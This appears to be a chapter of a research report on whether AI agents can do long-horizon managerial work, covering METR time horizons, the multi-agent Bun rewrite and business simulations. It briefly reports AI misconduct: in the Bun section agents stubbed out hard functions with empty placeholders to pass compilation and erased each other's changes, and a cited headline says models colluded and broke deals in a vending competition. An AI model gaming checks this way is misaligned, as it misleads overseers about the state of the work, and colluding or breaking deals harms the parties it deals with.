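A model's *context window* is the most text it can process at once. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, distinguishes the size of this window from the number of steps in a task and from whether the system keeps information between sessions. A larger window therefore doesn't by itself give a system long-term memory.

At each step, the agent in the cost example processes 100,000 tokens, including about 8,000 new ones that it reads or writes. If those 100,000 tokens contained only its most recent work, they would cover 18 minutes. Even a million-token window would fill up in three hours, and the agent would have to retrieve anything older from storage.

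The *harness*, the software around the model, handles this. It saves messages and records, has the model write notes before old text drops out of the window, searches the notes at later steps and inserts whatever seems relevant. A mistake in any of these operations can cause a bad decision even if the model reasons perfectly. Suppose a supplier mentions in March that its warehouse lease ends in November. If the notes omit this or the October search misses it, the agent will plan the Christmas season as if the warehouse will still be available.

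Developers can also train models for work that exceeds the context window. *KLong* (2026) describes an agent that learned first from long demonstrations cut into overlapping or successive pieces, then by reinforcement learning with progressively longer time limits. It outperformed strong competitors on very long tasks and also improved on other coding tasks. But all these tasks end, and *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes work that is complete on delivery from responsibilities that stay open as new events occur. An agent with an open responsibility has to keep track of what it is waiting for and what it still has to do, even when nothing is happening. Much of a shop manager's job consists of such responsibilities, so better performance on long coding projects is only indirect evidence that an agent could do it.

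### One agent directing many

A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog suggests that if a single agent can do only eight hours' work, a coordinating agent could get around that limit by cutting a project of any length into eight-hour pieces. Whether this works depends largely on checking. If a project has five pieces that must all succeed, and the model has a 50 percent chance of success on each attempt, the project succeeds 3 percent of the time without checks. If a reliable test detects each failure and the model can try every piece up to four times, the figure rises to 72 percent, assuming that the attempts are independent and the finished pieces fit together.

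Extra agents do little for work that has to happen in order. When Sinha and colleagues ran several attempts at the addition task in parallel and took the majority answer, the length of run increased only marginally, whereas longer reasoning in a single attempt increased it greatly. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, also limits speed. If a share q of the work must happen in sequence, n agents can finish it at most 1 / (q + (1 − q)/n) times as fast as one. For 64 agents, that is about nine times as fast if a tenth of the work is sequential, and less than twice as fast if half is.

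Staff schedules for twelve shops are easy to split among several agents, since each schedule depends mainly on that shop's own staff. A new pricing policy is harder to split because the right price in one shop depends on the supplier contract, the stock in the warehouse and the prices in neighbouring shops. Agents working on these separately would have to exchange information constantly, and one agent could undo another's work.

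### The Bun port

A software project in May 2026 shows how coordination can succeed when results are easy to check. Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software, wanted to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust to prevent a large class of memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that about 50 automated workflows translated the original 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, and he estimates that a small team would have needed a year. He used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was reporting on his employer's product.

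Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and had it write the decisions down as a guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file, two others looked for faults, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

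Coordination failed within minutes because the agents shared one working copy of the code, and some ran commands that hid or erased the others' changes. Sumner banned those commands and divided the work among four separate copies, with 16 agents on each. Later, when told to make the code compile, some agents replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders. He instructed the reviewers to reject long comments justifying a workaround, and the problem stopped within hours.

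Writing the code took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, so most of the 11 days went into making it work. The compiler, which checks code before it can run, found about 16,000 errors, which the workflow distributed among the 64 agents. The port then had to pass Bun's existing tests, which contain a million checks and work with either language. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23, and the port eventually passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, later found signs of the new version in his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. This supports Sumner's statement that Anthropic had put the port into everyday use.

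The case is strong evidence that AI systems can complete a very large project under one supervising engineer, but weaker evidence that an AI system can be the supervisor. Sumner chose the goal, decided to translate everything at once, read the output for most of the 11 days and changed the process when it went wrong. The workflows automated part of a manager's job, mainly assigning tasks and arranging reviews. Nobody ran the same port with a single agent, so it isn't known how much using 64 agents helped.

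The old program also defined what the new one should do in almost every situation, whereas a retail chain has nothing comparable to test next year's plan against.

### Managing people with the same methods

People can refuse a task, answer late or negotiate. *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which an AI agent led the work and called on a person for preferences, creative ideas or permission. It compared this with an arrangement in which the person led and used the same model, GPT-4o, as an assistant. Each of the 32 participants worked for 15 minutes under each arrangement, half planning trips and half writing story outlines. AI leadership improved performance, and it reduced participants' workload on tasks where AI has the advantage.

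This is a direct test of an AI system allocating work to a person, and the result was favourable. But the traveller planning a trip was both the worker and the customer, so they had good reason to cooperate. The agent did not have to assign anyone unwelcome work, such as a Saturday shift, and it never had to deal with the same person again the next day.

Better step accuracy, reasoning before acting and reliable memory should all help with managing people. An AI manager that forgot a promise about holidays would lose trust, just as a person would. A second model acting as an independent reviewer could also catch some mistakes, such as a schedule that leaves nobody to open a shop or a contract with no remedy for late delivery, but it couldn't tell from an application whether a candidate would stay for a year.

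The methods that helped Bun most depend much more on quick, easy checks. An agent can rewrite a function until it passes a test, but a retail chain can't appoint four managers to the same shop and keep whichever one succeeds. Sumner could also see within hours whether a new rule had stopped the agents from cheating, while the chain would have to wait months to judge a new way of choosing shop managers.

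## Tests of how long a task AI can complete

The Bun port was a single project, whereas METR compares models over several years by giving them all the same tasks and relating their success to how long the tasks take people. Many forecasts of long-running AI extend the resulting trend.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's test, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, uses 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest take less than 30 hours. To set each task's length, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do it as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take. The professionals are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire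 or freelancer could finish in two hours. An employee who knew the code might need much less time.

Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results:

**success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)**

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the 50 percent time horizon, and β determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent time horizon, the task length at which the curve reaches 80 percent success, is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

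Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has the highest result on these tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) gives its horizons as 17.4 hours at 50 percent success and 3.1 hours at 80 percent. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable, so the calculations below use 16 hours as the 50 percent horizon, which makes β about 0.84. The curve then gives a success rate of 91 percent on one-hour tasks, 76 percent on four-hour tasks and 32 percent on 40-hour tasks, although METR's set contains no task that long.

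A model with a 50 percent success rate may succeed every time at some tasks and fail every time at others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Across all models, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83 percent of the sets of repeated attempts were either all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if the attempts were independent.

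Trying again therefore helps less than the earlier example of a five-piece project suggests. There, allowing four attempts at each piece raised the chance of success from 3 to 72 percent. But if the model can never do a third of such pieces, the chance can't exceed (2/3)^5, or 13 percent.

### Values and doubling times

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
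| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The first three values come from January 2026. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent.

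The growth rate depends on the starting year and the choice of tasks. METR found a doubling time of 196 days from 2019 onwards (about 3.6x a year), 131 days from 2023 (about 7x) and 89 days from 2024 (about 17x). On METR's earlier set of 170 tasks, the doubling time from 2024 was 109 days (10x a year). *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post, gives the same growth rate but forecasts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of spending on compute.

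METR's series on the 228 tasks ended with Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next major update, published in November. It added tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

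### Why METR distrusts values above 16 hours

To measure a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it had few left. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Claude Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, according to the forum post *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the task set as nearly saturated.

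With so few failures on long tasks, the fitted curve depends heavily on occasional failures on very short ones. METR tested this by refitting the curve as if Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record had fewer failures. Removing the failures on short tasks made the curve steeper, which lowered the 50 percent horizon but nearly doubled the 80 percent horizon to over two hours.

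Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public lowered the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a handful of machine learning tasks. Measurements of how long tasks take humans are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. Because of these errors, the tasks listed as longest are often overestimated, and correcting for this might lower the model's 50 percent horizon by another 25 to 40 percent.

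All these changes keep the result within METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours, so they don't contradict its estimate, but they make it hard to tell whether progress has sped up. Timothy B. Lee (2026) says in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact. The growth over three years is much more certain, because a twofold error hardly matters when the horizon has risen from minutes to many hours.

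### From hours to a work month and a work year

Despite this uncertainty, anyone can extend the trend to longer tasks:

**time needed = doubling time × log₂(target / present horizon)**

A work month is 167 hours and a work year is 2,000. Starting from 16 hours, it takes 3.4 doublings to reach a month and about 7 to reach a year. Starting from 3.1 hours, it takes 5.8 and 9.3. The table starts at the beginning of May 2026 and uses doubling times of four months, close to METR's trend since 2023, and seven months, close to METR's trend since 2019.

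| Task length | Success rate | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work month | 50% | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| Work month | 80% | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| Work year | 50% | August 2028 | May 2030 |
| Work year | 80% | June 2029 | October 2031 |

These dates are for software tasks like METR's, not for managerial work.

Malo and colleagues made the same kind of projection with uncertainty bands and got somewhat later dates. They fitted a line to the leading models since 2023 and found that task length doubled every 129 days. At 50 percent success, this trend reaches a work month in September 2027, with a band from April 2027 to February 2028. The trend since 2019 reaches it in November 2028. At 80 percent success, the trend since 2023 reaches a work month in September 2028 and a work year in January 2030, while the trend since 2019 reaches them in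 August 2030 and August 2032.

Their dates are later partly because they left out Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon exceeded 16 hours, and measured from the fitted line instead of the best result. By implication, their faster line stood at about 12 hours in May 2026. Their bands are also too narrow, because they show only how the dates change with the choice of models and don't allow for errors in human completion times or for a different set of tasks.

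To test how well an earlier projection would have worked, Malo and colleagues also fitted a trend to models released before February 2025 and compared it with the eight leading models that followed. All eight did better than the trend, by a median factor of 3.6. A forecast based on the older data would therefore have been about eight months behind, assuming a doubling time of 129 days. The result doesn't show whether the faster growth will last.

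Longer tasks may not follow the same pattern either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI and compared this with how long it took people. Difficulty barely rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Beyond 30 hours, difficulty could level off again, letting models advance quickly, or rise steeply enough to hold them up for years.

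Under METR's definition, a task that takes a work year has to be a coherent unit, such as debugging a complicated system in which every repair uncovers new faults. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel.

Much of a regional manager's year would not meet this definition. Drawing up fifty weekly schedules for each of twelve shops is a short task done 600 times, with some information carried over from week to week. Choosing suppliers, prices and shop locations that work together is closer to one long task. An AI system with a horizon of hours could therefore handle much of the manager's routine work. The rest would not necessarily require a 2,000-hour horizon, but nobody has measured how many hours of connected thought it involves.

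### From software to management

METR's test leaves out much of what makes managerial work difficult, including the collaboration that most months-long work requires. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. A program scores every task, and few tasks involve a scarce resource or a severe penalty for a single mistake. A regional manager works with other people on a fixed budget, and a single bad supplier contract can spoil the year's results.

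Witkin concludes that the test provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many knowledge workers. That is overstated, because some of this work is programming and much of the rest involves writing or analysis that a program can partly check. But his criticism is strong for management, where the features missing from the test make up most of the job.

METR found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models saw the screen poorly. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, though it found similar exponential growth in fields other than software.

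If managerial work lagged behind software by a factor of 40 to 100, it would be 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind. That is about two years if task length doubles every four months, and three to four years if it doubles every seven. AI would then reach 50 percent success on tasks that take a person a work month between spring 2029 and spring 2032, rather than between mid-2027 and spring 2028. The factor comes from a different kind of work, and nobody has measured it for management. Better vision may also have reduced it since METR measured it.

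The time a task takes a person may not be the right measure of how hard it is for AI. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed, although higher-priced jobs should usually take longer. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. The same could be true of management, where a decision that takes an hour may rely on years of experience.

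Models also showed weak judgement in METR's November update. When they designed new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a useful test is somewhat like setting goals for a team, because the designer has to decide what is worth finding out. But these two tasks are a small sample, and neither involves employees or money.

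Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. It finds that models handle much shorter tasks in those companies' real work than the forecasts imply. At 80 percent success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest if extended. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable detail, so the pattern may not hold at every company. Still, his evidence comes from companies with strong reasons to use AI well, and from real research work, which is closer to management than METR's tasks are.

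### Work that AI can check for itself

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an essay from spring 2026, estimates much longer horizons for software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and don't need many new ideas. It puts the 50 percent horizon for these tasks on 1 March 2026 at between a month and several years, or about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks. Its author had expected it to be only four times as long. At 90 percent success, the horizon was much shorter.

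AI systems do so well on these tasks because they can write tests and keep improving the program until it passes them. They make poor decisions along the way, but the tests reveal most of the resulting problems, which the systems can then fix. Developers can also use the same tests as rewards in training.

The essay distinguishes tasks that the AI can check itself, tasks that only its developer can check during training, and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. Performance differed most between the first two groups, which makes training on past business decisions less promising. A developer may know how a firm's past price rises turned out and reward a model accordingly, but the model can't check its next price rise before customers respond.

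Redwood's author tried the method on two software projects that would take people three to 30 years of work. The agents completed what looked like three to 12 months of useful work. On an AI research problem where the starting point was already well optimised, they made only between a few days' and just over a week's progress. They struggled to find good ideas, choose between them and divide their time, and they wasted much of that time waiting for experiments to finish. Even on the software projects, they set poor priorities and often stopped too early. The author thought 15 minutes of human advice a day would help a great deal.

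These were informal trials by one researcher, but their results match the rest of the evidence. The agents were good at carrying out work but poor at allocating effort, which is a large part of a manager's job. The person who gave them 15 minutes of advice a day was in effect managing them.

The Craft suite, a more recent project, had similar strengths and weaknesses. This open-source attempt to recreate twelve commercial programs, including Photoshop, Word and Excel, accumulated 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days in autumn 2026. Malo and colleagues found that at least 61 percent of its changes named an AI as co-author. But the project's own plans listed nine of the programs as early test versions and three as less finished than that, with a median rating of 50 percent ready for real work. Thousands of tests can show that a spreadsheet adds correctly without showing that an accountant would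 trust it with a year's books.

Redwood and Naam disagree about how far AI performance on real work lags behind performance on METR's tests. In March, Redwood estimated that the horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies was a half or a third of METR's, and did not think the gap was growing rapidly. In November, Naam argued that it was growing every month. They may disagree partly because Redwood's comparison uses a 50 percent success rate, while Naam's clearest evidence is for 80 percent. If both are right, models are attempting longer real tasks about as quickly as METR's trend suggests, but becoming reliable at them more slowly. For the retail chain, that would mean more good first drafts of contracts and prices, but a director would spend almost as long checking them.

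### How success falls as tasks get longer

An AI manager needs a higher success rate than 50 percent on decisions that are costly to reverse. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert one success rate into another. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains, success falls by half with each additional 50 percent horizon:

**success rate = 2^(−t / h)**

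This is the step-accuracy formula from the previous section, with minutes of human work in place of steps. It gives an 80 percent horizon of 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon. Claude Mythos Preview's measured horizons are 3.1 hours at 80 percent and 17.4 hours at 50 percent, a ratio of 0.18. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's figures imply an 80 percent horizon of roughly 1 hour 10 minutes and a ratio of about 0.10.

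Some of this gap probably comes from METR's curve fitting. Failures on very short tasks flatten the curve, which raises the 50 percent horizon and lowers the 80 percent one. For recent models, other reasonable ways of fitting the curve can double the 80 percent horizon. The rest could arise because agents fail less often as a task goes on. Ord adopted this explanation in February 2026, withdrawing his earlier view that the failure rate was constant, after another researcher, Fergus Hamilton, fitted curves in which the rate could change with task length. In those fits, the failure rate fell with task length for the leading models, and faster for people.

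The choice of curve matters most on tasks much longer than any METR has tested. On a task ten times as long as the 50 percent horizon, which is roughly a work month for the best model of spring 2026, a model with a constant failure rate would succeed once in a thousand attempts. If the failure rate instead falls as sharply as the steepest decline Hamilton found for leading models, it would succeed about once in 16 attempts. METR's curve gives one in eight.

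*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curve cannot establish whether an agent's failure rate falls during a task. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent horizon of two hours on half of all tasks and 50 hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate in each group. As tasks lengthen from almost nothing to two hours, overall success drops by 26 percent. From ten to twelve hours it drops by 4 percent, because the agent already fails almost all ten-hour tasks in the first group. The combined failure rate therefore falls even though the rate within each group is constant.

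Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether an agent's failure rate changes during the task. If the rate is constant, the agent is as likely to succeed in both of two attempts at a one-hour task as in a single attempt at a two-hour task. If two successes at the one-hour task are more likely, the failure rate rises during a task. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no convincing case of a falling rate. The results for all five leading models in METR's first release pointed to a rising rate, as would be expected if early errors caused later ones.

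This finding is fragile. In the newer data, only three of the five leading models that Zhao could test in the same way had a rising rate. When he used only tasks with measured human times, none of ten models did. The method also assumes that a long task is like a short one that goes on for longer, but METR never tested the same task at several lengths. Difficulty might instead grow faster than the time humans need. Zhao is the paper's only author, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics, though he checked it himself.

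The answer would affect how a retail chain should supervise an AI manager. If the failure rate falls, a director could watch the system closely for the first few weeks of a new project and then step back. If it rises, the director would have to keep checking, or regularly restart the system with a clean record of what it has done. The tests by Sinha and colleagues suit this question better than METR's data because they followed one task over many turns, but that task was adding numbers.

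The table shows how much requiring higher reliability shortens the horizon for a model whose 50 percent horizon is 16 hours. The last column uses METR's curve with the slope calculated for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Required success rate | Horizon with a constant failure rate | Horizon on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min |
| 90% | 2 h 26 min | 1 h 11 min |
| 98% | 28 min | 10 min |
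| 99% | 14 min | 4 min |

On METR's curve, the time horizon would have to double eight more times for the model to complete 98 percent of tasks that take a work week. That would happen at the end of 2028 if the horizon doubles every four months, or at the end of 2030 if it doubles every seven. Both dates depend on an untested part of the curve. Zhao cites an analysis by Jonas Moss in which allowing for differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length changed the 80 percent horizon by about a factor of ten, equivalent to one or two years of progress.

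METR does not publish 99 percent horizons because it would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, almost all free of errors. If 2 percent of the tasks were broken, a perfect model would score 98 percent and its 99 percent horizon would be zero. Such a test would take much longer to assemble for managerial decisions. A region that appoints five shop managers a year would take 60 years to make 300 appointments. A developer could collect that many in one year from 60 such regions, but would then have to wait to find out how the new managers performed.

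## Simulated companies and teams run by AI

Developers can test a model's managerial ability without waiting for real customers and staff, either by having an expert grade a document the model writes or by putting the model in charge of a simulated company.

### Graded documents

GDPval, a test that OpenAI introduced in autumn 2025, grades documents from 44 occupations, including general and operations managers, financial managers, sales managers and supervisors of shop staff. Each task is to produce something a person in the job would hand over, such as a report or a spreadsheet, and takes an expert about seven hours on average. According to Epoch AI, another expert ranks the model's version against a human professional's without knowing which is which.

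In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6 percent of these comparisons, GPT-5 38.8 percent and GPT-4o 12.4 percent, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can already do some work tasks*. Newer models have since replaced all three. Sales managers' tasks were among those the models did best. But the results covered only 220 tasks, an average of five per occupation, so they are weak evidence about any one kind of manager. Claude Opus 4.1 was especially good at formatting and slide layout, which suggests that graders rewarded appearance as well as substance.

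Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* concluded that AI could already handle discrete, well-defined projects when it received all the necessary context. In the retail chain, these would include the monthly report and perhaps the staff schedules. A memo proposing to close a shop could also earn a good grade, but the test doesn't require the AI to close the shop and then change the plan when the landlord demands a penalty payment. The person who wrote the task has also already noticed that the shop needs a decision, which is part of the manager's job in a real chain.

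Some newer tests make the model find the context itself. Turing's *CEO Bench* gives the model more than 1,100 files from the first financial year of a fictional mattress-and-sleep business, including contracts, payroll, board papers and staff chat. Finance and operations staff wrote more than 500 tasks about the business, and the first release scores models on 40 of them. This is closer to office work, but the model still answers set questions about a year that has already ended.

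### Conflicting advice and teams of workers

A manager also has to reconcile what different people want. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark also called CEO-Bench. In each of 13 scenarios, a model moves capital between the units of a company after hearing from the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing, who have different information and priorities. A program scores the plan. The five models scored 79 to 93 for obeying the company's constraints, but only 58 to 70 for making changes of a suitable size. Models that engaged more with the conflicting advice tended to make less decisive plans.

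These results are weak evidence about the best systems of 2026, because the five models were mostly small or old, and each tried each scenario only once. A single model also wrote all four advisers' views and the final decision in one answer, so no adviser could surprise the chief executive or withhold information. The scoring program compares the plan with strategies the designers considered acceptable and does not calculate whether the company made money.

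Masters and colleagues built a simulator, MA-Gym, to test the manager agent they had proposed. In one example, the agent is producing a quarterly report for a client when one section fails a check, so it has to stop the work and find another way to finish. In late 2025, they tried manager agents based on GPT-5 on 20 workflows. The agents could complete the goal, respect the constraints or finish quickly, but could not reliably do all three together.

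This is a serious weakness because the aims conflict. Checking a supplier's insurance takes time, but skipping the check may break a company rule, and a purchasing manager who signs on time does not make up for breaking the rule. GPT-5 is now an old model, though, so the result describes the problem better than it describes what current systems can do.

### Small simulated businesses

In a simulated business, a model's earlier decisions also affect the situations it faces later. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. The model orders stock, sets prices, bargains with suppliers and pays daily fees. Andon Labs, which created the test, averages each model's final balance over five runs.

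Claude Fable 5 turned $500 into about $5,700 on average. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026) reported a higher average balance of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5 in a test where it competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The two figures may not be comparable, because competitors affect how much a machine can charge.

*YC Bench* has a model run a startup for a simulated year, starting with $200,000, and tests whether the model records useful information and acts on it months later. Only three of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4, increased their starting capital, and each finished with more than $1 million on average. The best models concentrated on one or two clients early, and each success reduced the work needed on later projects for those clients.

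In both businesses, a manager can do well by finding something that works and continuing to do it. A larger company often has to spend heavily for months before it knows whether its plan works.

### A software company over 500 days

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) is a simulation with this delay. A model runs NovaMind, an invented company that sells software subscriptions and starts with $1 million and no customers. The model's score is the company's cash after 500 simulated days. If the balance falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends. The model has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising, paying for product development, adding computing capacity and negotiating with large customers. It can also search a database of 19 tables and write programs to analyse the company.

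The simulator has 26 groups of customers. Each customer has a private budget and standard of quality, and the standard rises with the price. With each bill, customers compare the available plans and cancel if none is good enough. The model has to infer their preferences from sales, cancellations, support requests and social media posts.

The expected number of new prospects in a customer group each day is:

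**new prospects = reputation × room left in the market × season × economy × reaction to the company's posts × demand surges × (leads from advertising + referrals)**

Because the factors multiply, one early mistake can reduce all later results. If poor service halves the company's reputation within a group, the same advertising budget brings in half as many prospects.

NovaMind incurs costs immediately, but their benefits can take weeks to appear. Research projects finish at uncertain times and improve the product by uncertain amounts. Competitors raise customers' expectations and copy some of NovaMind's improvements, although they are slower to copy those aimed at a particular customer group. The economy also has good and bad periods, and the model receives economic data late.

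Chen and colleagues tested 16 models three times each. At the start of each simulated week, they cleared the model's history except for its instructions and a memory file it could edit. Twenty-five of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Only three models finished any run with more than the starting $1 million.

| Manager | Best final cash | Bankrupt runs | When bankrupt runs ended |
|---|---|---|---|
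| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 | Day 385 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 | Around day 190 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 | Day 134 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4 million | None | |
| Rule-based program | $15.8 million | Not reported | |

The exact days for the two Claude models can be calculated from their average survival times. With only three runs per model, the failure rates are very uncertain. One bankruptcy in three runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent.

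GPT-5.5's best completed run ended with $33,000 and GPT-5.6 Sol's ended with $11.3 million, but each model went bankrupt in two of its three runs. An owner choosing a manager would care about the bankruptcies as well as the best result, because a real chain of shops can't repeat a year and keep the best outcome.

The stronger models showed some managerial skill. Claude Fable 5 let its cash fall to about $626,000 by day 30 while it invested, then rebuilt it. It put 88 percent of its development spending into improvements for particular customer groups, compared with 11 percent for Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in every run. Claude Fable 5 also wrote programs to forecast payments and cancellations, and kept revising its plan late in the simulation.

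Two of the three profitable companies, however, lost all their customers before the run ended, GPT-5.6 Sol's by day 420 and Claude Opus 4.8's around the middle of the run. Each model had made its money in an early boom and then let the business disappear. This makes sense when the score counts only final cash, but an owner usually wants a company that can keep operating after day 500.

The software around the model, or harness, also affected the results. Claude Fable 5 did worse in Claude Code than in the researchers' simple harness, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Chen and colleagues suspect that both tools' instructions steer models towards software engineering. A low score may therefore reflect an unsuitable harness as much as poor judgement.

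Another experiment shortened the simulation to 50 days, and no model finished above $1 million. The paper interprets this as weakness even at short-term coordination. But the best run of all was well below its starting balance on day 30, so a loss on day 50 may only reflect early spending on building the company.

### What the rule-based program knew

The program that beat every model is very simple. It charges $12, $25 and $55 for its three plans and never changes the prices. It serves one customer group, spends $6,000 a day improving the product for that group and, from day 20, $750 a day advertising to it. It stops optional spending if cash falls to $100,000 and adjusts computing capacity according to recent use. It does no market research or negotiation.

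The program had two advantages over the models. It looked up the best advertising channel in the simulator's own table, whereas the models had to work it out from their sales. Chen and colleagues also tried 24 combinations of settings for the program in the same simulated world used for the test, then reported the best one. Each model had three attempts and couldn't carry lessons from one to the next.

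The second advantage was probably at least as important. Advertising was only a ninth of the program's daily spending on its chosen group, and a model can find a good channel by comparing results. Choosing the right price, customer group and level of development spending is harder, because a model has to risk the company's cash to test each choice. The program's $15.8 million therefore shows what was possible with hindsight, not that a manager with fixed rules would beat AI in an unfamiliar market.

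The set of profitable models also changed within weeks. On their June project page, Chen and colleagues listed GPT-5.5, rather than GPT-5.6 Sol, as profitable alongside Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They noted that one of the three Claude Fable 5 runs stopped when the model refused a request, and that Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes answered in its place during the other two.

Chen and colleagues report no runs by human players, so it's unclear whether an experienced executive would beat the program or go bankrupt too. They tested 16 mid-2026 models in one simulated world and didn't include later ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

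### Twenty seasons at a football club

*FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested people as well as models. Its simulation puts a model in charge of a football club for 20 game years, with about 340 to 400 decision points. The model buys and sells players, negotiates contracts, invests in facilities and young players, and picks the team. A board judges results and finances and can fire the manager. All 16 clubs choose their first squads with the same budget.

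Nobody in the game, including a player's own club, knows the player's true ability. Scouts provide estimates, but each scout has a permanent bias. When a club rejects a bid, it secretly raises the price it will accept. At each decision point, the model doesn't see its earlier conversation, but it receives a summary of the club's position, its last ten actions and a notebook it writes for itself.

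For a club that completes all 20 years and gains value, the score is:

**score = 18 × ln(1 + H/60) + 10 × ln(1 + V/40) + 6 × ln(1 + M/80)**

H is the score for honours, with 100 points for winning the league and 20 for finishing in the top four. V is the club's gain in net worth after inflation, and M is the value of its squad, both in millions of game credits. Wang and colleagues tested 15 models in three worlds against 15 scripted rival clubs.

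| Manager | Average score or individual result |
|---|---|
| Script that can see hidden information | 95.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 88.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.4 |
| Best of six people | 74.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, the lowest-scoring model | 36.9 |
| Careful script without hidden information | 17.1 |
| Script that does nothing | −0.9 |

Claude Fable 5 reached about 95 percent of the informed script's score, but the logarithms make the gap look smaller than it is. If the whole 4.6-point difference came from V, the informed script's club would have gained nearly 60 percent more value than Claude Fable 5's.

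Two of the six people completed the 20 years, and the other four lost their jobs for good partway through. None of the six had played before, so their results are a poor guide to how professional managers would do. They also told Wang and colleagues that they struggled to work out which decision had caused a bad season, which suggests the simulation captures a real difficulty of management.

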